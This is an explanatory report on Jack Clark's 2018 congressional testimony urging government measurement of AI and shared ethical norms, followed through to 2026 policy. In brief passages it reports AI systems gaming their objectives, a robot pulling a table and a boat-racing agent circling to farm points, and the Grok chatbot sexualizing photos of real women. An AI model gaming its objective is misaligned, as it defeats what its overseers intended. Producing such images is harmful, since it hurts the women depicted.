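# Jack Clark's April 2018 testimony to Congress on measuring AI and setting norms for it

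## What was the hearing, and who testified?

On April 18, 2018, the US House Subcommittee on Information Technology, part of the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, held a hearing on artificial intelligence (AI) and public policy. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Robin Kelly of Illinois was its senior Democrat. The four witnesses were Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director of OpenAI, an AI research company in San Francisco; Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association; Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI; and Ben Buchanan of Harvard University. Clark asked the federal government to do its own measuring and forecasting of AI progress, to help set ethical norms (shared expectations about conduct, without the force of law) for AI developers, and to pay for more training.

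The hearing was the last of three that the House Oversight Committee held under the title "Game Changers". At the first, on February 14, members heard from Intel, the chipmaker NVIDIA, Georgia Tech and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Hurd said he wanted to finish the series with a clear idea of how the United States could remain the world leader in AI (*Game Changers*, 2018). Kelly spent her opening statement on biased algorithms and on how few women, African Americans and Hispanics worked in the technology industry.

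The witness list for the second of the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018) hearings, held on March 7, has officials from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. The third hearing, in April, covered public policy. In its notice for that hearing, *Game Changers* (2018), the committee summed up the series in one question: what is the government's appropriate role in the challenges and opportunities that AI brings?

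Privacy took up much of the afternoon, though the list of topics also included bias, ethics, transparency and global competitiveness. It had recently come out that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had improperly obtained the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had answered questions in Congress the week before. Kelly raised the scandal in her opening statement, along with the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which exposed the data of more than 140 million Americans. She then used nearly all of her first round of questions to ask Buchanan about protecting personal data. FedScoop's *Experts advise lawmakers on how to overcome AI’s ethical challenges* also covered privacy, adding that another data firm, LocalBlox, had been found that same week to have left 48 million records on an open server. None of Clark's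 three recommendations dealt with personal data.

Each witness filed written testimony in advance and then had five minutes to speak. The official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018), contains the speeches and the questions but omits the prepared statements, which are separate documents. Several arguments appear only in those statements, including Clark's technical case for taking AI seriously and Shapiro's objection to a big federal program.

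### Clark, OpenAI and the AI Index

OpenAI was not yet widely known. Route Fifty (2018), a news site for state and local government, introduced Clark as "the director of Open AI", and FedScoop called the company a think tank. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, described it as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company" whose goal was to ensure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity. He said it had produced new algorithms, tools for other researchers, policy work, research on AI safety, and a system that could beat human champions at the strategy game Dota 2. In his spoken statement he called it just an "organization" and left out "non-profit". He left the word out again fourteen months later, when he described OpenAI to another House committee as a "research and development company" in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019).

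Clark worked on policy and communication. According to the biography the U.S. House posted with the hearing papers, he wrote Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research with more than ten thousand readers. He had also just joined a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

Clark's other role, helping to run the AI Index, bears more directly on what he told Congress. The project, which is linked to Stanford University, collects data on AI progress, and Clark had sat on its four-person founding steering committee. Yoav Shoham, the Stanford computer scientist who conceived the project, said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that people discussing AI were in many ways "flying blind" for lack of data. The first edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), separated "how much"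 measures, such as conference attendance and venture capital, from "how good" measures, such as scores on tests of image understanding and theorem proving. Clark took at least one of his figures for Congress from this report: the number of US jobs on the site Indeed that required AI skills had grown 4.5 times since 2013.

The Index was a small operation funded by Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Toutiao and Stanford's long-term study of AI. Shoham conceded that the first report was very US-centric and left out government and corporate investment. Clark therefore came to the subcommittee having tried to measure AI with modest resources and having seen the gaps in the data.

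### The technical background

Clark's written testimony briefly explained why AI had become a policy matter. His premise was that the technology's capabilities define its threats and opportunities, so the rate of progress sets the conditions in which governments make policy. His account began in 2012, when several researchers, including OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, used a neural network to get unprecedented results on a well-known image recognition task. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Developers train one by running it on a large set of examples while a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors.

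The 2012 system correctly identified the objects in an image about 85 percent of the time. By 2017, Clark wrote, accuracy had reached around 98 percent, higher than that of people who had tested themselves on the same task.

Other records roughly match Clark's figures. Computerworld's *Stanford AI Index finds rapid technical progress, industry growth* reports that the error rate in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, fell from 28.5 percent in 2010 to below 2.5 percent, according to the AI Index. But Clark didn't explain how the contest was scored. These are "top-5" results, which the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* defines as counting an answer as right if the correct label is among the program's five best guesses. The same report dates the first better-than-human result to 2015, though beating people in this contest requires much less than seeing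 as well as they do.

Clark said that speech recognition had improved in a similar way, and that techniques invented in 2014 had enabled computers to produce fake images, audio and video that approached photorealism. All of these advances relied on the same essential machinery, much of which was in the public domain, and it ran on widely available hardware. He concluded that progress was, "if anything", likely to accelerate.

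That last step is weaker than the rest. Free methods and ordinary hardware are a good reason to expect that more people will work on AI and that its results will spread, but they do not show that the pace will rise. The image contest could not show it either, since a score of 98 percent leaves almost no room for improvement. To support the claim, Clark would have needed harder tests and a steady record of what was going into the field, which is close to what he was asking the government to supply. He also said that the new systems could make mistakes that seem "alien" to their own developers, which might keep them out of work that requires ironclad guarantees.

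He then recommended that policymakers and AI researchers talk regularly to work out ethical norms for responsible innovation. He also said the government should pay for more doctoral places in AI and more retraining of workers, because demand far exceeded supply. The University of California at Berkeley had admitted 46 of 2,229 applicants for AI doctorates in 2018. Finally, he recommended that the government measure AI's progress and capabilities to keep policymakers informed.

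### Shapiro, Lyons and Buchanan

Gary Shapiro spoke for the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 2,200 companies and runs CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas. In *Testimony of Gary Shapiro*, he credited American success on the internet to private leadership supported by "government research and light-touch regulation", and expected the same formula to work for AI. (Intel's witness had urged the subcommittee to take a "light touch" in February.) He wrote that the country did not need a "high-profile, top-down initiative" from Washington.

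Shapiro's written testimony objected to a top-down government initiative on AI, but it also described governments that were pursuing one. China had set a goal of a $150 billion AI industry by 2030 and was putting $2.12 billion into a research park in Beijing, and France had just announced a plan of its own. Shapiro argued that the United States already led in both research and commercialization, and that no country had managed to copy its internet industry on a significant scale. He still asked the government for flexible rules, open trade, immigration policies that would let foreign graduates stay and build companies, patent reform, and the use and promotion of strong cryptography. He softened his message in his spoken remarks, leaving out the objection to a top-down initiative and replacing "government research" in his formula with "a qualified talent pool".

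Shapiro said more than the others about the benefits of AI. His main example was AlertWatch, a system that analyzes patient data for anesthesiologists during surgery. He wrote that it had significantly reduced heart attacks and kidney failure at the University of Michigan's hospitals and shortened the average stay by a day. He named no study and didn't say how many patients were involved, so the claim is hard to evaluate.

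Lyons ran the Partnership on AI, a very different kind of organization, though some of the same companies backed it. Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded it, and by April 2018 it had more than 50 members, including civil society groups and universities. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, Lyons (2018) explained that its purpose was to study and formulate best practices for AI, to improve public understanding and to give companies, researchers and critics a place to argue. For-profit and non-profit members had equal representation on its board. She wrote that the Partnership was "not a lobbying organization" and offered it to Congress as a source of expertise instead. She did not repeat the sentence about lobbying in her spoken remarks.

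The Partnership was still young and had few actual practices to show the subcommittee. It had set up working groups on three subjects: AI in safety-critical settings such as healthcare and transportation; fairness, transparency and accountability; and the effects of AI on jobs. Its members had also agreed on eight broad tenets, including that people should be able to understand how AI systems operate. Lyons, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House, asked Congress for little beyond its support for conversations of this kind.

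Her approach was close to Clark's idea of norms, but the two witnesses belonged to the same fairly small circle. OpenAI had a representative on the Partnership's board, and by December both witnesses were on the steering committee of the AI Index, according to *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018).

Buchanan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center who studied cybersecurity and AI, was the only academic on the panel. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Ben Buchanan*, he described modern AI as a triad of data, computing power and learning algorithms. He told the subcommittee that, for many policy purposes, data was the most vital part to understand. He later summarized the triad in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research center: "Machine learning systems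 use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

He had changed his mind by 2020, when he argued in Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* that policy discussions often neglected computing power, on which progress depended. He explained the change in late 2025, after serving as an AI adviser in the Biden White House, in the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. The "scaling laws" that researchers established between 2018 and 2020 had persuaded him by showing how AI performance improves as computing power grows.

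With Cambridge Analytica in the news, though, the members wanted to hear about data. In his written testimony, Buchanan warned of theft by hackers, misuse by the collectors, and "secondary use", in which an organization gathers data for one purpose and later uses it for another. Attempts to anonymize data often failed. As partial remedies, he suggested processing data on the user's own device instead of a central server, and using differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to each person's data.

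Kelly asked him to explain the second in layman's terms, and he gave an example using coin flips. Suppose someone asks every member of Congress, "Have you committed a crime?" Each member flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the member flips again and lets the second flip decide between yes and no. A yes doesn't prove that a particular member committed a crime, but the total can still be used to estimate how many did. About a quarter of all members will say yes by chance, so if 30 percent say yes, the extra 5 points must come from the half who answered truthfully, which makes the real share about 10 percent.

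Buchanan also worried that security research lagged well behind the technology. He warned that attackers could mislead an AI system's learning mechanisms and cause it to make bizarre decisions, and that nobody yet knew whether automation would ultimately favor hackers or defenders. He singled out AI safety, the work of keeping deployed systems aligned with their designers' intentions, as "too frequently neglected". He wrote that researchers had "barely scratched the surface" of this problem, which he distinguished from Terminator scenarios.

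Buchanan was more pessimistic about jobs than Shapiro, who expected AI to create many more than it destroyed. He cited work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to make the point that even if theory predicts new jobs will replace those lost to automation, they may not appear.

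## What did Clark want the government to measure, and who would do it?

Clark argued that AI's capabilities determine both its threats and its opportunities. If so, anyone making policy needs to know how fast those capabilities are growing. In his written testimony, he added that if more people in government spent their time measuring AI, more of them would understand it and could write sensible policy. He also wrote that, however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, nothing guarantees a correct view of a subject better than "learning about it yourself". In effect, he was arguing for in-house expertise rather than dependence on panels like his own.

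Clark was more expansive in person, calling for "a kind of measurement moonshot" that would show policymakers and the public where the technology was heading, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. When Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, asked how worried people should be about AI-assisted cyberattacks, Clark replied that competitions and government measurement would provide "a kind of early warning system". He wanted an agency to tell people if an AI capability was about to cause something really bad. As a more everyday example, he told Kelly that nobody had a good economic model of what happens to jobs when a new industrial robot arrives in a manufacturing region, so nobody could say where to spend money on retraining.

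The second step is the weakest. Specialists in a federal laboratory may understand AI very well without lawmakers learning any of what they know, and Clark didn't say in 2018 how that knowledge would reach lawmakers.

Clark noted in writing that several agencies were already doing some of this work. DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, IARPA, ran competitions and paid for research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, was developing some of the metrics. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, were studying the subject, and Clark had taken part in a GAO-led study. He asked for more competitions, long-term funding for measurement, and a "concerted cross-agency effort" in which each agency would track the AI that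 mattered to its own field. He suggested that one agency could lead the measurement, and that NIST "may be a logical agency" for that. He also asked, among "more unconventional ideas", whether Congress should revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had advised it from 1972 to 1995 and produced more than 700 reports. He gave no budget or staff numbers for these proposals.

### Competitions, and the Medicare question

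Clark liked prize competitions, in which a government agency sets a technical goal and teams compete to meet it, because they measure a technology and advance it at the same time. His main example was DARPA's series of races for self-driving cars. In the first, in 2004, no vehicle got further than about eight miles into a desert course of more than 140 miles. Five vehicles finished the next race, in 2005. The races made the field's progress easy to see, and Clark credited them with enabling the self-driving car industry. He also cited DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs attacked and defended computer systems, and xView, a set of satellite images that a Pentagon technology unit had just released for a contest. In writing, he suggested new competitions in robot manufacturing, drone navigation, and the safety and predictability of AI systems.

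Hurd asked what the competition for AI would be. Clark proposed "a multitude" of competitions, since every agency has its own data and problems. His examples were healthcare for the veterans' department, environmental decline for the Environmental Protection Agency, and government waste for the Oversight Committee itself.

Hurd then asked how Clark would grade 50 teams trying to tackle overpayments if the health department released protected Medicare data to them. Clark explained that AI researchers call the goal they give a system its "objective function", and that the system will work towards that goal even if it is the wrong one. He suggested scoring teams on the time it takes a person to pass through the Medicare system. He said he was thinking it through on the spot and couldn't think of anything too bad that would happen, but he advised measuring and analyzing before setting the goal.

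The advice was better than the example, because Hurd had asked about overpayments and processing time does not measure them. A program that instantly approved every claim would win the contest and probably increase overpayments. A better test would use claims that auditors had already checked and kept secret from the teams. Each team would earn points for the overpaid dollars its program caught and lose points for every correct claim it flagged.

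Clark gave two examples of how this goes wrong. Later in the hearing, he described a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle. It learned to pull the table towards itself instead. The next year, in written testimony to the House Science Committee, he described a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which usually went with winning. The program found a lagoon where it could spin in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly while the boat burned.

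### Were the four gaps real?

In his written testimony, Clark listed four things that, while working on the AI Index, he had found nobody could measure properly. The first was the progress of self-driving cars, because the companies kept their performance figures secret. This was somewhat overstated, since California already required companies testing on its public roads to report each year how far they had driven and how often a human had taken over from the software, and it published the results. But companies drove on different roads, and cautious safety drivers take over more often, so the figures were a poor guide to who was ahead. Other states required less, and Arizona, where an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian a month before the hearing, required no such reports. Since 2021 federal regulators have also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.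 This has made more data available, though crash reports are more useful for tracking harm than for tracking how fast the technology is improving.

He had a stronger case for the second gap, the lack of standard environments for testing robots. Amazon had run an annual contest in which robots picked items off shelves and stowed them, but it ended in 2017. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) wrote that they understood Amazon had dropped it because progress was slower than the company had hoped. They still counted robotics among the fields that were hard to evaluate. Laboratories differ in their physical surroundings, experiments are expensive, and the hardware breaks. Better AI doesn't remove these obstacles. Simulators make comparison cheaper, but a good score in simulation doesn't prove that a robot can work with real shelves.

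The third gap was information about where governments and companies were using AI. In 2019, after looking for such data for the AI Index for more than two years, Clark wrote that it was "piecemeal and partial". People usually learned that an agency or company used an AI system from a vendor's press release, a news report or a leak. The government has since done more about this gap than about the other three. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Since 2023, the Census Bureau has regularly asked a large sample of businesses whether they use AI, though a yes or no answer doesn't show what the system does or how well it works.

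Finally, Clark complained that there was "little coordinated evaluation" of whether AI was ready for fields like healthcare. Some evaluation did exist. One week before the hearing, the Food and Drug Administration had cleared, after a clinical trial, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The agency has since authorized more than a thousand AI-enabled devices. But it reviews products one at a time and does not review software that falls outside the definition of a medical device. In his 2019 written testimony, Clark cited a STAT News report that IBM's Watson system had sometimes recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments.

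### From a weather service to a design

By June 2019 Clark was describing what he wanted as a publicly funded "weather forecasting service" for AI. His written testimony that month was more specific. It proposed that the government continuously test AI products on the market for harmful failures, beginning with bias, and that NIST might build a "bias test suite". He asked for more openness about which AI systems federal agencies buy, and supported the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which would have given NIST more money. In his spoken statement, printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he said regular government testing should show Americans what these systems are good at, what they are bad at and "who they're failing".

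Clark set out the design in the 2021 paper, which he wrote with Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, after he had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, another AI company. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Governments would measure and monitor both the AI systems already in use and AI research. Officials could test the systems for bias, robustness and potential for misuse. They could follow the research through published papers, scores on standard tests, and the money, data and computing power going into the field.

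Several of their examples show what officials would learn from this. ImageNet, the photograph-labeling test that Clark described to Congress in 2018, has harder variants, one made of naturally confusing photographs and one of cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. If scores rise much faster on the original than on the variants, the programs are getting better at the test without becoming equally dependable elsewhere. If research on hacking with AI is growing faster than research on defending against it, a government can put more money into defense. A language model's potential for benefit and harm depends directly on the computing power used to develop it, so officials who know where the most computing power is in use have an early idea of who will have the most capable systems.

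Whittlestone and Clark later gave explicit reasons for doing the work in-house. Officials who run the measurements can fit them to the decisions they face, learn skills that other parts of government can use, and reuse the tools without going back to a contractor. Outside researchers could still do much of the work, but the government should set the objectives and keep the core datasets, search tools and indexes. They also recognized a weakness in the 2018 argument, which was that a measurement body might have no connection to the right parts of government. They called this the "natural failure mode" and proposed starting with small pilot projects, each meeting a particular policymaker's existing need.

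Clark and Whittlestone suggested that governments rank AI products by qualities such as fairness or energy use, as the Energy Star program does for appliances, so that companies would compete for a high place. Clark's warning about goals applies to this proposal too, because companies would compete on whatever the ranking measured, and that might be no closer to fairness than points were to winning the boat race.

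### NIST's testing center and the OTA

NIST did become the main federal tester of AI, but only five years later and in response to different concerns. In 2019 it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark cited this work as a model. In late 2023 the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to test the most advanced models, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it the next year. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

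ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the center as "tiny", without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research, which is far from a moonshot. Officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models (the most capable ones), but it had not released the text as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Clark had wanted measurement to inform citizens as well as officials. Without publishing its research, the center can still warn the White House, but it does little for anyone else, including Congress.

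Some public work continues. In July NIST announced an AI Technology Evaluation that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Exclusive data is useful because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first test from Scale's partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This is the mixed model Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, provided the government sets the objectives. Scale is not a disinterested partner, though, because Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49 percent of the company in 2025.

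The center also lacks a firm legal basis. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

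Clark's "unconventional" idea did worse. In 2019 House appropriators approved $6 million to restart the OTA, but the funding didn't become law. A review Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the bodies Congress already had. By then GAO had set up a team for science and technology assessment, which it later expanded. This gave Congress back part of what it had lost in 1995. But GAO's assessments, like the OTA's, mostly bring together what experts already know. They help members understand AI, but they don't replace an agency that runs its own tests.

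### Testing duties in the 2026 bills

Congress is now considering proposals that go well beyond anything Clark asked for. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three of them in the newsletter Transformer on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ over who does the testing:

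| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Compliance with federal safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approval before a model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

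The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Clark's argument for in-house expertise. Clark wanted officials to know the rate of progress, and the act would also let them restrict it. Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem to be that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. They also write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, so the present "voluntary" system may be less voluntary than it sounds.

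The FRONTIER Act's definitions rely on the kind of early indicator that Whittlestone and Clark recommended. The July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Regulators can apply this threshold before anyone tests the model.

These duties would have little effect without people to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for mandatory testing, which would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The paper also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors, because with only about five frontier companies to cover, government testing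 could be faster and more independent.

### Can the government measure what companies keep to themselves?

The first of Clark's four gaps points to a problem with government measurement. If self-driving companies won't share their figures, a government office can measure only what they choose to hand over, which may be nothing. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, raised this problem when she testified alongside Clark in 2019. She said companies hide behind claims of corporate secrecy, and she asked Congress to make them waive trade secrecy where it interferes with oversight.

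Whittlestone and Clark instead wrote that governments should test what is on the market and should not seek "privileged access" to corporate information beyond what an ordinary customer could get. Testimony at the 2019 hearing had already included evidence that this can work. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, had tested an Amazon facial analysis product and found that it made no mistakes on white men but got 31 percent of women of color wrong. She hadn't needed Amazon's cooperation to run the study, which she told the committee an Amazon vice president had tried to discredit. Published research can also be revealing, as when OpenAI worked out from papers that the computing power behind leading AI systems had grown 300,000-fold in six years.

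This is a good answer for products on sale, but a much weaker one for frontier models. Companies use their newest models internally before customers can buy them, and they publish less than they used to. OpenAI's charter, which Clark attached to his 2018 written testimony, said the organization expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the amount of computing power used in training. An official with a customer's access would learn about such a model too late to give early warning. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by putting government evaluators inside the companies and having them test models before even internal use.

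Access isn't enough, because evaluators also need to know what to ask for. Clark made a related point in his 2019 written testimony. He said companies were cautious with officials, and that this was reasonable when the government seemed to lack people who could discuss the technology in detail. He added in a footnote that he could be blunt about this because OpenAI had no commercial products at the time for a regulator to restrict.

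## Why did Clark prefer shared norms to export controls and new rules?

In the first recommendation of his written testimony, Clark proposed that researchers, companies and policymakers work out ethical norms together to address the misuse of AI. AI is dual use, meaning that it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. The technology that helps diagnose tumors from x-rays, for example, can also help surveil or target people. AI is also software, which spreads easily and runs on standard hardware, and people develop it all over the world. Clark therefore concluded that "traditional control regimes" did not seem to apply.

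Clark wanted developers to "think twice" before releasing anything others could easily use for harm, and to examine their own work as an attacker would. In his spoken statement he added that there could be norms about what to publish, about safety research, and about discussing a technology's downsides in public. He wanted the government to bring the right people together and to follow the norms itself when it used AI in areas like law enforcement. He wrote that this would cost little relative to what it achieved, and he offered to run a workshop in Washington on the misuses that worried officials most.

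Clark was open to regulation but expected norms to come first. He wrote that once developers had agreed on conventions, these could become "templates for law", and he told Connolly that measurement would let the government make "the appropriate regulations before harm occurs". The reason he gave in person for starting with norms was that the technology was developing "far too quickly" for existing regulatory tools. This counts against norms too, since he defined them as a "global sense of what is right and wrong" to do with AI, and it is hard to see why the world would agree on that faster than Congress could pass a bill.

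### Deepfakes and the malicious use report

Clark used deepfakes as his example of what could happen without norms. The software appeared in late 2017 and made it fairly easy to put a celebrity's face on an actor in a pornographic film. He wrote that there was "no indication anyone was harmed as a direct consequence", ignoring the women who had not consented to the use of their faces. He worried more about political uses. A recent demonstration at MIT had mapped Donald Trump's face onto Barack Obama's, and he called the potential for automated propaganda "chilling and real".

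He had helped to write a much longer account of such risks two months earlier. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered how people might use AI over about the next five years to attack computers, physical targets and political life. Its 26 authors came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and several other organizations. One of its main arguments was that AI could reduce the human work an attack requires. For example, a hacker who writes a deceptive email for one particular victim is more likely to succeed than one who sends the same message to a million people, but the tailored email takes more work. AI could do that work for every victim. Kelly quoted the report in her opening statement, and Connolly later asked Clark about the same passage.

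Clark and his co-authors asked AI researchers to consider misuse when choosing what to work on, and to alert the relevant people when they could foresee a harmful application. They were more tentative about publication. Reproducing a system from a vague description takes much more skill and computing power than reproducing it from the code, the trained model and a tutorial. Withholding details makes misuse harder, but it also slows honest research. They suggested studying several compromises, including assessing the risks before publishing, as many computer security researchers already did, and "central access", in which customers use a system on the developer's servers without getting the code. They also warned companies not to cite misuse as an excuse for withholding details when their real motive was competition.

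Brundage and colleagues took controls more seriously than Clark did before the subcommittee. They wrote that limiting the spread of code was unlikely to prevent misuse completely, because some people would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal the code. But in an appendix they raised the idea of monitoring computing hardware, much as inspectors monitor fissile materials and chemical plants. They noted that this would be valuable if governments later wanted "enforceable limitations on how hardware could be used". Clark didn't mention the idea to Congress.

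### Issa's question about export controls

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, preferred a more traditional approach. He said the weaponization of AI was inevitable and that its tools disproportionately favored American companies. The United States had put strict export controls on dual-use satellite and nuclear technology, so he asked Clark whether the Commerce Department needed new, specific authority to do the same for AI.

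Clark called this "a question of existential importance", but said that export and arms controls "do not really apply here", according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. He said AI ran on consumer hardware and relied on "math that you can learn in high school". "You can't control a specific thing with this AI technology," he said. Instead, he proposed norms, a shared understanding of what makes a system safe, and tracking AI's capabilities. He didn't say whether the department had the authority.

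Issa asked whether the people who make a powerful tool should also build in a way to prevent its misuse. Clark agreed that developers had a social responsibility to make their tools safe, and said that OpenAI and Google's DeepMind had teams for this. He then raised the harder problem of how to "make sure everyone uses it". He had just begun to describe two stages when Issa interrupted. Issa said that the CIA director had gone to meet Kim Jong-un because the North Korean leader couldn't be trusted with the tools that had reached him. For that reason, Issa said, he "might have a different view on the export controls". He moved on to medical records, and Clark never got to say how norms would bind someone who didn't want to follow them.

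### Do norms restrain a developer who wants to ignore them?

In his written testimony, Clark was confident that norms would make a big difference, "because we know that it works". His evidence was that when researchers showed that AI systems were biased, the companies running them had usually made substantive changes without "hard laws". He also cited AI Now, which had worked with communities likely to be affected by automated decisions and had drawn up recommendations for the public sector.

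An audit from that February fits the first claim. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, had found that facial analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and another colleague repeated the test later in 2018, all three companies had cut their error rates. But the companies had good reason to fix the problem anyway, since a product that works on more people's faces is a better one. Amazon, which disputed Buolamwini's findings, didn't stop letting police use its software until June 2020, during nationwide protests over policing. Clark also named no agency that had followed AI Now's recommendations.

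OpenAI soon tried a publication norm on itself. In February 2019, when Clark was its policy director, it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Two graduate students released a replication that August, and OpenAI released the full model in November. The delay gave people time to study the risks, but OpenAI could not make anyone else withhold a similar model.

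Clark later gave Congress figures that illustrate this problem. In June 2025, as head of policy at Anthropic, he appeared before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, wrote that Anthropic had put 24 worrying questions about biological weapons to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused four, while Anthropic's Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic was testing a competitor, and its own models let through about half of the questions. Still, anyone could download DeepSeek's model, and whatever norms American companies had agreed on did not make it refuse more.

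Deepfakes allow a longer test of the argument. Reddit and other sites began cracking down on them within months, and Brundage and colleagues thought this had probably slowed their spread at least somewhat. But the software stayed in circulation. In January 2026 even a large developer, Elon Musk's xAI, had a chatbot, Grok, that was turning photographs of real women into sexualized images at users' request. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry and investigations by several governments.

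The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Several large platforms had already banned these images, which partly supports Clark's idea that norms can serve as templates for law. But the law came more than seven years after deepfakes appeared, and after teenage victims had campaigned for it, so it was the kind of "reactive regulation" he had hoped to avoid. It covers people who publish the images and platforms that host them, but it does not cover developers merely for releasing the software, and Clark most wanted to change developers' norms.

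Fake videos of politicians also appeared. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a Poynter count that Nieman Lab (November 2026) cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...*. Some of these ads were not deceptive and only used AI in place of stock footage. But one fake showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue the candidate never gave, as Fortune (October 2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...*. Campaigns had a strong reason to ignore any norm of disclosure. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it.

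### Chips, models and ideas

Clark's 2018 argument against export controls is still convincing for mathematics and published methods, which officials can't take back, but it is much weaker for chips. Although consumer hardware was enough to run a face-swapping program at the time, the computing power used to train leading models was already growing fast. Developers now train such models on many thousands of specialized chips. These are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so a government can restrict their sale.

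In October 2022, the United States barred sales to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just under the limits, and officials tightened the rules a year later. The Trump administration has since loosened some of them. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in July. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for the more powerful H200 case by case. As of June 2026, its policy was still to keep Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line, out of China.

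Clark came to support these controls. In his 2025 written testimony, he described AI as "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem", and his first recommendation was to maintain and strengthen the limits on chips. He acknowledged that the limits would take time to have their full effect and that Chinese buyers had exploited loopholes. In Anthropic's own tests, DeepSeek's R1 models were only about six months behind the American frontier when they came out, so the controls had not yet put China far behind. That December, his colleague Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

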